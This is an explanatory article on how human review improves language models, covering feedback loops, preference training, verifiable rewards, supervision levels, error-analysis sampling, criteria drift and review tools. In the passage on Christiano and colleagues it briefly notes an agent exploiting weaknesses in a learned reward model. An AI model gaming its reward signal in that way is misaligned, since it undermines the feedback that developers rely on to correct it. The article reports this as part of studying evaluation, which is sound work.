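# Human Review in Improving Language Model Reasoning: Tools, Costs and the Limits of Automatic Evaluation

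## How feedback improves a language model, and where people come in

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most training consists of predicting the next piece of text on web pages. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this objective differs from doing what a user asks, helpfully and safely. Developers use feedback to narrow the gap. They run the model, judge its outputs, change something and run it again, a cycle called the improvement loop. People, other models or ordinary software can do the judging, and developers disagree about how much of the judging they can take away from people before the loop stops producing real improvement.

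### Once round the loop

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) includes a school algebra problem that asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. The model calls the numerator x, sets x/(3x − 7) equal to 2/5, multiplies out to get 5x = 6x − 14, and answers 14. The full record of this run is called a trace, and it contains the request, any written reasoning, any calls to tools such as a calculator, and the final output. The algebra before the answer is the reasoning trace.

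The attempt then has to be graded. A person could read the algebra and mark each line. A second language model, called a judge, could be given the problem and the solution and asked to grade them. Or a few lines of code could compare the final number with 14. The result of a mechanical check like this is called a verifiable reward when the developer uses it as a training signal. Test suites can check computer programs in the same way, and proof checkers can check formal mathematics.

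Suppose the model tries the problem eight times and reaches the correct answer, 14, twice. One common training method, group relative policy optimization, gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*). In this example, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the attempts with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable, and the process repeats. If all eight attempts had failed, or all had succeeded, every reward would have equaled the average and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

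No person looked at any of the eight solutions. A loop is closed when no person judges outputs while it runs, even if, as here, somebody chose the problem and wrote down the answer. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves the term for loops that also apply their own improvements without human review. It calls a loop "human-on-the-loop" if the signal is automatic but people audit the results and decide what to deploy, and it places nearly all of the surveyed work in that category. The sample leans heavily towards 2026 and excludes AI companies' unpublished work, so it is a better guide to published research than to practice inside the leading laboratories.

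### What feedback can change

In the algebra example, the feedback changed the weights. It can also change the model's instructions, the software and tools around the model, or the tests.

Writers on agents, which are models that work through a task with tools over many steps, make these distinctions slightly differently. *Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026) separates the model from the "harness", which is the code that drives it and any tools and instructions always included with that code, and from the "context", which is further instructions and skills kept outside the harness. *The agent improvement loop starts with a trace* (Crowder, 2026) adds that a developer needs evidence from traces to know which layer to change. Both articles were written for LangChain, which sells software for collecting traces and so stands to benefit from this advice, but the cases below seem to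 support it.

Instructions take the least effort to edit, but they can still be hard to get right. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how a team tried to stop Claude from searching the web for things it already knew while keeping its ability to do long research. This took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests. Who writes the instructions can matter too. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark of "skills", which are written procedures that an agent loads when it needs them. Human-written skills raised pass rates by 16.2 points, while model-written skills gave no measurable gain. Chen and colleagues then closed the gap by applying the improvement loop to the skills themselves, having models revise them against evaluation results.

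*Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) shows how feedback can improve the software around a model. It describes a system that OpenAI and Thrive Holdings built for a network of accounting firms to read clients' papers and draft their tax returns. In one worked example, accountants keep filling in a field for rental properties that the system has left blank. The software may not support the field, the extraction step may miss a pattern, the source document may be the wrong one, or the code that passes values to the tax program may be faulty. The grader could also be wrong, in which case the draft was fine. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigates and proposes a fix, which engineers review.

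At launch, a quarter of the returns had at least 75% of their fields correct, and six weeks later 86% did. These are the builders' own figures, without a comparison group. Still, the system took on harder returns over the season, which should have lowered the numbers. The fixes the team lists are edits to code and graders, and none involves retraining the model.

Faulty tests can make a model look much weaker than it is. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because the key held 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. With those bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. The tests and the harness changed together, so it is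 unclear how much each contributed, but retraining the model in response to the 42% score would have addressed the wrong problem.

### Who or what gives the verdict

Mechanical checks are fast, cheap and repeatable, and Anthropic recommends them wherever they are possible. They work best when they examine results in the world. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, for example, the check can query the airline's database for the reservation. But mechanical checks test only what someone specified. In one airline test, Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. Checks can also accept flawed reasoning, as a check on the final answer would if two mistakes in the fraction problem cancelled out and left 14. Lightman and colleagues listed such false positives as a known defect of automatic grading.

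Many outputs have no answer key. Deciding whether an essay is clear or a support agent was polite requires a reader, and a model used as a judge costs less than a person. Chen and colleagues use "verifier" for evaluators with guarantees of soundness and "judge" for evaluators without them. The distinction matters because a judge's verdict is itself a model's output. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, presenting the answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Adding a reference solution to the prompt cut the failures to 3. The answers it was judging misled GPT-4, even though it could solve at least some of the problems when asked directly. Models have since become far better at mathematics, so these failure rates are only of historical interest.

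Developers still check the other two against human judgment, which is slow and expensive to collect. It also needs interpretation. When an accountant files a return that differs from the machine's draft, the difference may be a correction, a personal preference, or a value that the tax program carried over from the previous year. Srinivasan and colleagues needed the accountants' help to tell these apart before any correction could become a task for an engineer.

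### From human preferences to verifiable rewards

Modern methods began with people choosing between pairs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. Nobody could watch everything the agent did, so the team trained a second network, a reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each clip a total score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and rises as clip 1's lead grows. The team then trained the agent to earn high predicted scores. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The team also found that collecting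 comparisons throughout training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, an early sign that gathering feedback only once may not be enough.

Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to training language models to follow instructions. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked model outputs. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, then used it to train GPT-3. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Later in 2022, *Constitutional AI* replaced human labels for harmlessness with labels from a model, although it started from a model that had already been trained with human feedback to be helpful.

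In 2023 Lightman and colleagues had people label individual steps in a model's reasoning as positive, negative or neutral, producing 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A reward model trained on these labels was better at picking correct solutions from a large pool than one trained on final answers. In the same year Zheng and colleagues coined the term "LLM-as-a-judge" and reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

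*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training that replaces the reward model with a checking function. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) credits *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) with showing that rewards for final outcomes can draw out strong reasoning without labels on steps. This does not contradict Lightman and colleagues, who used their reward models to choose among finished solutions without changing the model that wrote them. By late 2025, training with verifiable rewards had become a leading way to improve models on mathematics and code, according to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025).

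The newer methods are used alongside the older ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, states that the company still engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

### Five levels of human supervision

Yang and colleagues describe this history as a ladder of five levels, based on what people must keep supplying for the learning to continue. This is more careful than describing it as a steady removal of people.

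| Level | Where verdicts and tasks come from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0: per-instance human supervision | A person provides an answer, preference or judgment for each training task | The 14 written beside the algebra problem |
| L1: human-grounded evaluation | A reusable reward model, rubric or judge applies people's criteria to many outputs | A reward model that has learned from contractors' rankings |
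| L2: reward beyond human evaluation | Rewards come from the model's confidence, agreement among its attempts, available references or events in an environment; the tasks still come mostly from outside | The most common answer among many attempts counts as correct |
| L3: experience beyond human design | The system also generates or selects tasks and environments as it learns, within goals and limits that people set | One model sets problems for another to solve |
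| L4: autonomous co-evolution | Tasks, rewards and model adapt together; people supply intent, safety constraints and independent oversight | An idealized end point |

The algebra loop was closed, since no person read or judged its outputs while it ran, but it sits at L0, the lowest level of the ladder. The levels depend on what a loop will need from people in the future. Although scoring was automatic, somebody has to supply an answer for each new problem, and in expert fields those answers are expensive.

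The levels classify sources of supervision, so one training pipeline can involve several. Training on human preferences spans L0, where people make the comparisons, and L1, where the reward model reuses them. Program tests can also belong to different levels. A suite that an engineer writes for one task is close to L0, while a fixed set of game rules belongs at L2 because it can score any number of new attempts. The tax system depends on accountants correcting individual returns, which is L0 supervision, although its builders call it "self-improving".

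Yang and colleagues state that a higher level on the ladder does not indicate greater capability or reliability, and each step up brings its own kind of error. In the earlier fraction problem, for example, two of the eight attempts reached the correct answer, 14. If five of the other six had agreed on 7, a majority vote would have rewarded those five and penalized the two correct attempts.

People also remain involved at every level. They set the objectives, provide the initial data, build the tools and environments, impose the safety limits and carry out the audits. Human involvement is therefore a matter of degree, and a claim that a loop runs without people means little unless it specifies which of these inputs they no longer provide. Even the strongest automatic signal cannot check everything. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, and can do so for as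 many proofs as a model writes, but it cannot check whether the formal statement matches the theorem the mathematician had in mind.

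## Reading outputs to find out what goes wrong

Developers need to know what is going wrong before they can decide whether to change the model, its instructions, the software around it or the tests. Many teams start informally. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on language models. Twelve described "vibe checks", in which they try the system and judge it by their reactions. Only three could explain clearly what they did. Some teams also had plenty of evaluation results but could not act on them, because they could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the step that looks up documents or the model.

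In error analysis, a reviewer reads a sample of traces, notes what went wrong in each, groups the notes by kind of failure and counts the notes in each group. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, call it the most important activity in evaluation. They sell a course on the subject, and the numbers they recommend are rules of thumb from work with clients and students. They adapted the method from qualitative research, where the note-taking is called open coding and the grouping is called axial coding.

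### From notes to counts

Suppose a developer has an assistant that answers tax questions. The developer draws 100 traces at random from the past month, and a tax adviser reads them. In one trace, a user asks whether they need to file a return. The assistant looks up last year's guidance, correctly compares the user's income with the threshold given there, and tells the user they don't need to file. The adviser writes, "Used last year's threshold."

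The adviser has no list of categories to choose from at this stage. *Error Analysis for LLM Applications*, a guide from Langfuse, which sells software for recording traces, warns that reviewers who start with a list of expected failures tend to find those failures. It also recommends describing behaviour without guessing at the cause. "Said it could not search the web, although its instructions allow it" is a better note than "search tool is probably broken", which may be wrong and can lead an engineer to investigate the wrong part of the system.

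The adviser also noted only the first thing that went wrong. The assistant's conclusion was false too, but only because it relied on the old threshold. Stopping at the first failure saves time, but if the assistant had also made an unrelated arithmetic error later in the trace, the adviser would not have recorded it. Counts of first failures therefore understate problems that tend to come late in a trace. Husain and Shankar suggest recording every independent failure when reviewers have time.

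The adviser judges 18 of the 100 answers to be wrong. Grouping the notes shows that nine answers apply an outdated rule, five contain an arithmetic mistake, three ignore a fact the user gave, and one fits none of these groups. An engineer can tell where to look from a label like "outdated rule" but not from one like "inaccuracy".

A language model can propose a first grouping, but it tends to put notes together because they sound alike. Langfuse gives the example of a phone-support chatbot that someone built for a parent and that talks like the parent's child. The model grouped two complaints together: that the bot failed to say it was not really the child, and that it actively played the child, including by making emotional remarks. A human reviewer separated them because they required different changes to the instructions.

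The groups also change as reviewers read more, so they have to go back to outputs they have already read. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), researchers read 900 traces by hand, many of them tens of thousands of tokens (small pieces of text) long. They read the three models' traces in turn, noting patterns, and returned to the earlier models' traces to look for patterns they first noticed in a later model. Without that step, a failure that a reviewer learned to recognize at trace 80 would look rarer than it was.

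The developer can use the counts to decide where to start, but they are imprecise. With 18 wrong answers in 100, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 12% to 27%. The ranking of error types is also uncertain. If outdated rules and arithmetic mistakes were equally common, 14 such errors would still split nine to five, or more unevenly, about 42% of the time. Langfuse's chart for the phone-support bot puts impersonation at 58%, but that is 11 of 19 labelled traces, and the guide calls the figures illustrative. The sample also deliberately over-represented long, slow and expensive conversations, so its percentages can differ a good deal from the rates users encounter.

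### How many traces to read

If a failure affects a fraction p of conversations, a reviewer who reads n random traces has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of encountering it at least once. For a failure in 3% of conversations and a sample of 100 traces, the chance is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Share of conversations with the failure | Chance of seeing it in 30 traces | Chance of seeing it in 100 traces | Traces needed for a 95% chance |
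|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 3% | 60% | 95% | 99 |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 2,995 |

The last column is roughly 3 divided by the frequency. By the same rule, a reviewer who reads 100 random traces without finding a certain failure can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 3% of conversations. On a service with 50,000 conversations a month, the failure could still affect up to about 1,500 of them.

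Seeing a failure once may not be enough either, because one odd answer is hard to recognize as a kind of failure. A reviewer who reads 100 traces has about an 81% chance of seeing at least two examples of a failure that occurs in 3% of traces, but only about a 26% chance if it occurs in 1%. The single "other" in the tax sample could be a fluke or the first example of a failure that happens every day.

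Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, advise reading at least 100 traces and continuing until new ones stop revealing kinds of failure or changing the existing ones. Langfuse suggests stopping after 20 traces in a row with no new category. That is a weak guarantee. If the unseen kinds of failure together affect 5% of conversations, the formula above gives a 36% chance that 20 random traces contain none of them. The rule is good enough for finding common problems, which are usually the ones to fix first, but it provides little evidence about rare ones.

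Smaller samples are useful for checking significant changes to the system. hamel.dev's *What's a minimum viable evaluation setup?* (2025), from Husain's website, suggests spending half an hour reviewing 20 to 50 outputs after each one. Reviewing 50 outputs would almost certainly expose a new fault that affects 10% of conversations, but would have about a one-in-five chance of missing a fault that affects 3%. For a fuller repeat of the analysis, hamel.dev's *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025) recommends at least 100 fresh traces per cycle.

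### Looking for rare failures

Reading 299 traces for a good chance of finding one example is a poor use of an expert's time. When the developer has some idea of where a failure might occur, looking there is faster. Suppose the tax assistant goes wrong for some people who moved abroad during the year, and 5% of users mention such a move. The adviser reads 40 of those conversations and finds the failure in eight, or 20%. If the failure never occurs outside this group, it affects about 1% of all conversations (0.05 × 0.20). The adviser now has eight examples to learn from and a rough estimate of how often the failure occurs. A random sample of 100 conversations would have had a 37% chance of containing no examples.

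The estimate depends on knowing how large the group is, and on somebody having thought of people who move abroad. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, list several other ways to choose traces: clustering similar ones and taking some from each cluster, looking at extremes such as very slow responses, using a classifier that flags likely failures, or following up negative feedback. Each method misses some problems. A classifier, for instance, favours the ones it can already detect. Husain and Shankar therefore advise keeping some random traces in every batch.

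A team that reviews only the conversations where users complain will miss many failures, because users often don't know that anything has gone wrong. The person whom the tax assistant told not to file, for example, is unlikely to complain until a letter arrives from the tax office. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) each read 100 transcripts to work out a set of categories, then had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations with a failure, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. This is partly because most of the conversations were a single exchange, which left no room for a complaint. In longer conversations the share fell to 50%, so reviewing only those with complaints would still miss about half the failures. The exact percentages deserve some caution because a model assigned the labels.

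### Who should do the reading

Husain and Shankar prefer a single reviewer, a "benevolent dictator" who knows the subject and the users and has the final say. *Should product managers and engineers collaborate on error analysis?* (hamel.dev, 2025) suggests that engineers and product managers begin together, since engineers notice failed searches and tool errors while product managers notice that users are not getting what they expected. It suggests then shifting responsibility towards one expert, who judges results, such as whether an appointment exists, rather than whether the call to the booking software succeeded.

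Technical staff can misjudge outputs in either direction. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees, who worked on a voice system for cars, described watching people think aloud as they tried it. The system would do something only loosely related to the request, and the user would be delighted by what the developers saw as a bug.

A single reviewer is quick and fairly consistent, but no one else will catch what that person misses. Several reviewers need time to agree on what the categories mean. For *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), researchers sorting 705 user-reported failures of open-source models wrote a guide with definitions and borderline examples for 60 categories. They tried it on 50 reports and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. That much preparation makes sense for a classification that other people will rely on, but it is probably excessive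 for a team that wants to know what to fix this week.

How many people should grade each item also depends on whether it has a right answer. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, simulated different ways of allocating a fixed budget of human ratings, using data on subjective matters such as whether a comment is toxic. Rating more items helped more than adding raters per item when the aim was to match the majority's verdict, but capturing the range of opinion required more raters, often more than ten per item. They studied how to compare two models reliably rather than how to discover failures, but the distinction applies to both. One competent adviser can check whether the tax assistant used the current threshold, because that is a matter of fact. Ten readers might reasonably disagree about whether its explanation would alarm a nervous taxpayer, so one adviser's opinion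 is a weak basis for a standard.

Involving experts at all can be difficult. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026), one of the researchers spent 12 weeks in the summer of 2025 working within a team at a private US university whose three developers were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The developers first drafted grading criteria from online guides to good practice and found them too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid teaching experts, to improve the criteria that a judge would apply.

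The experts made the criteria more descriptive but struggled with the task, because they had to keep in mind that the judge was grading the chatbot while they were grading the criteria. One expert said it took a while to work out "what we were actually doing". They couldn't immediately see how rewording a criterion changed the judge's scores, so they made only small edits.

Afterwards the team asked experts to rate the chatbot's conversations. This soon proved too tedious, because the experts had to read each conversation in full, decide which criteria applied, give a rating and justify it. The developers took over, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how the experts would apply the criteria. They may have been right, but they could easily have checked by having both groups grade the same few dozen conversations. Fatigue also affected a separate exercise in which 18 experts held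 typed consultations with a simulated lecturer. One expert could manage only two or three at a time before the questions began to repeat.

This was one team at one institution. The experts trusted their own university and said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial product, so a company might have more difficulty getting experts to help. Most of their fatigue and confusion, though, came from the form of the work, which involved long rating exercises and an abstract discussion of how a judge should behave. Error analysis is closer to an expert's ordinary job of reading advice and saying what is wrong with it. Short batches with varied cases would probably help too.

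### Standards that shift during grading

Reading outputs can also change the reader's mind about what counts as a good one. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), having noticed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks. Shankar also co-wrote the guides above, so the study is not independent support for their advice.

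EvalGen works on one prompt and a set of outputs. GPT-4 reads the prompt and proposes pass-or-fail criteria, such as a limit on length, and the developer edits the list. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as Python code or as instructions for a judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen selects the candidate that best matches those marks, then reports how well the checks agree with the developer.

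A good match depends on two quantities. Coverage, C, is the share of bad outputs that the checks reject, and the false failure rate, F, is the share of good outputs that they reject. The alignment score is the harmonic mean of C and 1 − F, or 2C(1 − F) / (C + 1 − F). It is high only when the checks reject most bad outputs and few good ones.

The researchers first compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that picks criteria without human help. On 100 product descriptions, 49 of them bad, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones and SPADE's nine caught 49%, even though SPADE had human grades for every output and EvalGen had only 16. On 84 extracts from medical calls the tools tied, with EvalGen using three checks instead of five. So a person's choice of criteria made the set of checks smaller and in one case better. The checks were still poor, missing two-thirds of the bad outputs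 in the medical task and rejecting 39% of the good ones in the product task. The tests used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which are long out of date, so the comparison between the tools matters more than the scores.

Nine practitioners then tried EvalGen, thinking aloud, for up to 40 minutes each. Their task was to check a prompt that told a model to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. Seven began with criteria and two began by grading outputs. Both who graded first were glad they had, and one of the others said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting.

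The participants' standards changed in two ways. Some participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they had not foreseen. Some, often the same people, reinterpreted existing criteria. Two had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model failed to do this, they wanted to accept outputs in which most entities were proper nouns. Another began to wonder whether "no hashtags" meant that the model should not extract Nike from a tweet that mentioned it only as #Nike, or just that it should leave out the # sign. Several went back and changed earlier grades. One participant twice marked an output as bad to stay consistent with earlier grades, despite not believing it was bad.

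This uncertainty affected how people saw the finished checks. The nine participants rated whether the checks matched their grades on a scale from 1 to 7, and their answers ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4. Two participants with opposite views about #Nike received the same code, which looked for the # character. It suited only one of them, and no number of further grades would have helped the other, because none of the candidate checks tested what that participant had in mind.

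Nine participants are enough to establish that criteria drift happens, since the researchers observed it directly and their examples are specific enough to be convincing. But the study cannot show how common it is. Five of the nine showed each type of drift, and even if they had been a random sample, the true share of practitioners could be anywhere from about a quarter to four-fifths. They were not a random sample, because they had answered a Twitter post for people interested in the problem of who validates the validators.

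The set-up may also have encouraged drift. Most participants worked for less than an hour on a task the researchers had chosen, and probably had no settled views about entities in tweets. A tax adviser with 20 years' practice might change their criteria far less. EvalGen also collected one overall mark per output, which three participants found hard to give while keeping every criterion in mind. The researchers suspect that criteria never fully settle, and compare this to the way courts keep refining their standards as new cases arrive. The argument is reasonable, but a 40-minute session is too short to test it.

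The study also did not measure whether the revised criteria were better. Moving from "all proper nouns" to "most" might reflect a more sensible view of the task, or the reviewer might have been getting used to a weak model. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same doubt about its domain experts and lay users, who also changed their criteria after seeing outputs. The paper asks how much of this is genuine drift and how much is a response to quirks of the particular outputs. It considers this less worrying in lay users, whose role depends more on reacting to what they see.

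The evidence supports planning for revision. Reviewers should read outputs before they settle their criteria, and should revisit early grades when a criterion changes. However, not every standard should change to fit the outputs. Whether the assistant's threshold is current depends on tax law, and the adviser should not relax that requirement however many outputs they read. By contrast, the adviser may not know what "explains the answer clearly" means until they have seen several unclear explanations. Where it is hard to tell learning from lowered expectations, the adviser could write down the reason for the change and apply the new wording to a fresh batch, ideally alongside a colleague who has not seen the first batch.

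### Sharing the work with an agent

Going back over old traces is tedious, and software can do some of the work. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, published a set of evaluation skills, including Error Discovery, which guides a coding agent through an error analysis with a person. The instructions in ai-evals-course's *Error Discovery Skill* (2026) have five phases. In the first four, the agent studies the data, designs a page for reviewing it, builds the page and selects a varied set of traces. The fifth is the review, and the instructions restrict the skill to sessions with a person present.

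During the review, the person reads a trace and writes a note. The agent monitors the file of notes and updates the list of failure types after each new one. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) explains that the agent also checks earlier records for each new pattern and uses the notes so far to choose what the person should read next. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of selection active learning, where a system requests the labels that would help it most.

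Husain and Shankar want the reviewer to write notes on at least 30 traces before the agent suggests any failures, because early suggestions could bias the reviewer and crowd out problems that only someone who knows the product would notice. The agent then searches the remaining traces for similar cases, and the reviewer accepts or rejects each one. Developers can also have a model draft the whole list of failures without human notes, but this workflow depends on the record of human judgment that those notes provide. Thirty random traces would very probably include any failure that affects 10% of conversations, but would miss one that affects 1% about three times in four, so the notes help the agent much more with common problems than with rare ones.

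Rechecking old traces deals with only one kind of criteria drift, the addition of new criteria. If the adviser first notices at trace 60 that the assistant has ignored a fact the user gave, the agent can look for the same fault in the first 59. A change in what an existing criterion means is harder to deal with. The agent can find the affected traces, but the adviser has to reread them, because only the adviser can judge whether the old grades are still right.

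The workflow also changes what the counts mean. Husain and Shankar say that the reviewer no longer needs to read all 100 traces in order, since the agent can pick out the most informative ones. That saves time when the aim is to discover kinds of failure. But if the agent searches for outdated rules, it will fill the adviser's queue with them, and their share of that queue will be a poor estimate of how often users meet them. The count will also omit any that the agent fails to recognize. The figure of nine in 100 for the tax assistant is an estimate for all its users only because the adviser read every trace in a random sample. A team that uses an agent to find failures faster still needs a sample like that to estimate how common they are.

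## Choosing a review tool and a form of feedback

The adviser who reads 100 of the tax assistant's traces needs a way to view them and a place to record notes. A spreadsheet is enough for a first attempt, but an agent's trace can run to dozens of steps, which is too long to read comfortably in a cell. A review tool collects traces from the running system, queues those chosen for review, displays each in a readable form, records the reviewer's verdicts and exports them.

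It helps to plan the export first. Suppose an engineer opens the note "Used last year's threshold" three weeks after the adviser wrote it. The engineer needs to find the trace, know which version of the assistant produced it and see which part of the answer the note refers to. Each exported verdict should therefore include the trace's identifier, the system's version, the reviewer's name, the date and the place in the trace. Because reviewers' criteria drift, it should also include the wording of the criteria when the verdict was given. Otherwise nobody can tell which old verdicts to revisit after the criteria change.

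### A general platform or a purpose-built screen

Companies such as LangChain and Langfuse sell platforms that handle collection, queues and storage for almost any application. Their weakness is usually the display, because a platform designed for every kind of trace tends to show a list of nested calls with their raw inputs and outputs. To catch the outdated threshold in such a list, the adviser might have to open the search call and spot the year in the address of the page it returned. A screen built for the tax assistant could print the user's tax year beside the year of the guidance, and the adviser would see the mismatch immediately.

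hamel.dev's *What makes a good custom interface for reviewing LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends that teams build their own screen. A generated email should look like an email, and code should have syntax highlighting. Less important details can stay in closed sections that the reviewer opens when necessary. This saves the time that reviewers would otherwise spend hunting for the relevant part, while keeping the full trace within reach.

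Other features, such as keyboard shortcuts for labeling a trace and moving to the next, save only a second or two per use but are used hundreds of times. Buttons that file a bug or add a trace to a test set spare the reviewer from copying information between programs. A counter such as "Trace 45 of 100" encourages people to finish by showing how much is left. The tool can also show traces flagged by automatic checks first. If the team will later use the adviser's verdicts to check an automatic judge, the screen should hide the judge's verdict until the adviser has recorded one.

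This advice is based on experience rather than measurements, so a team has to estimate the savings itself. If a better screen saves 30 seconds per trace, a batch of 100 takes 50 minutes less, and the team recovers four hours of building time during the fifth batch. Coding agents can now build such a page during a guided error analysis, which reduces the building time further. The screen also needs maintenance, and hamel.dev recommends keeping it minimal and leaving out any feature that isn't worth maintaining. For many teams, it probably makes sense to use a platform for collection and storage and build only the page on which the expert reads the traces.

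### Six ways to mark one wrong answer

In the tax example, suppose the user earned 11,000, and the filing threshold was 12,000 last year but is 10,000 this year. The assistant searches for "filing threshold", opens last year's guidance, finds the figure of 12,000, compares it with the user's income and tells the user not to file. The adviser could record the failure in any of these ways.

| Form of feedback | What the adviser records | What the developer learns | Work beyond reading the answer |
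|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Thumbs down | Something is wrong | One click |
| Choice between two answers | Prefers the second, which explains itself better | The second is better in some respect | Reading another answer |
| Score | 2 out of 5 | Roughly how bad the answer is, if reviewers share a scale | Deciding between neighbouring scores |
| Free comment | "Used last year's threshold. This user must file." | What went wrong and what the right answer is | Typing a sentence |
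| Marked span | Highlights "below the 12,000 limit" and ticks "out of date" | Which words are wrong, and why | Selecting the words and a reason |
| Marked step | Marks the step that opened last year's guidance | Where the mistake entered the process | Reading the rest of the trace |

A thumbs down from the adviser has some value because the adviser knows the law. In the product, users rate the answers with the same buttons, and this user might well press thumbs up because the answer says there is no return to file.

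Choosing between two answers suits matters of taste, such as which explanation would alarm a nervous taxpayer less. It works badly here if both answers rely on the old threshold. The adviser would pick the better-written one, and a developer who trained on that choice would reward the writing. Scores don't show the reason for a rating. The adviser might give this answer a 2 because it is clear but false, and another a 2 because it is true but incomprehensible, and the developer would see the same score for both.

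Free-text comments are the most useful form of feedback for error analysis, because developers can group them into kinds of failure that nobody had foreseen. Software can count clicks and scores immediately, but someone has to group the comments before it can use them. Collecting a pass-or-fail verdict with a comment gives a team a result that software can count as well as the detail needed for error analysis.

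Forms of feedback differ less in cost than they appear to, because a careful reviewer spends most of the time reading. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed annotators as they judged pairs of long answers to deliberately difficult questions about a document. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds on average. Choosing it and also marking good and bad passages, with reasons, took 455 seconds, or 9% more. The gap would probably be wider for short answers. But a team that pays an expert to read a long answer and then asks only for a thumbs up or down wastes most of what it paid for. Users, by contrast, are reading for their own purposes and may spend a second at most on feedback.

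### Marking liked and disliked passages

CH-Wang and colleagues built their list of reasons much as a team doing error analysis builds its list of failures. In a pilot study, three annotators marked passages in 100 answers and explained each mark in their own words. The researchers grouped these explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, then gave them to four new annotators as checkboxes. The new annotators marked an average of 0.5 liked passages and 4.7 disliked passages per answer.

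All four annotators judged the same 100 items, so the researchers could measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, kappa is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ). It is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For the choice between two answers, kappa was 0.47. If the annotators preferred the first and second answers equally often, chance would produce 50% agreement, and a kappa of 0.47 would mean that two annotators agreed just under three-quarters of the time.

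Agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible. The researchers note that annotators did not have to mark every flaw, so one who skipped a passage might still accept a colleague's complaint about it. This is plausible, but they did not ask the annotators. Either way, a developer shouldn't treat an unmarked passage as approved. Marked spans are useful for showing an engineer what a reviewer objected to. To estimate how often answers contain an outdated figure, the developer should have the adviser record, for every trace, whether the answer contains one.

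Llama 3.1 8B, which had written the answers, then used the marks to revise them, rewriting one disliked passage at a time from left to right. In the tax example, the first revision might correct the threshold and the advice that depends on it, and the second might soften an abrupt ending. Each version and the next became a training pair, with the later version preferred.

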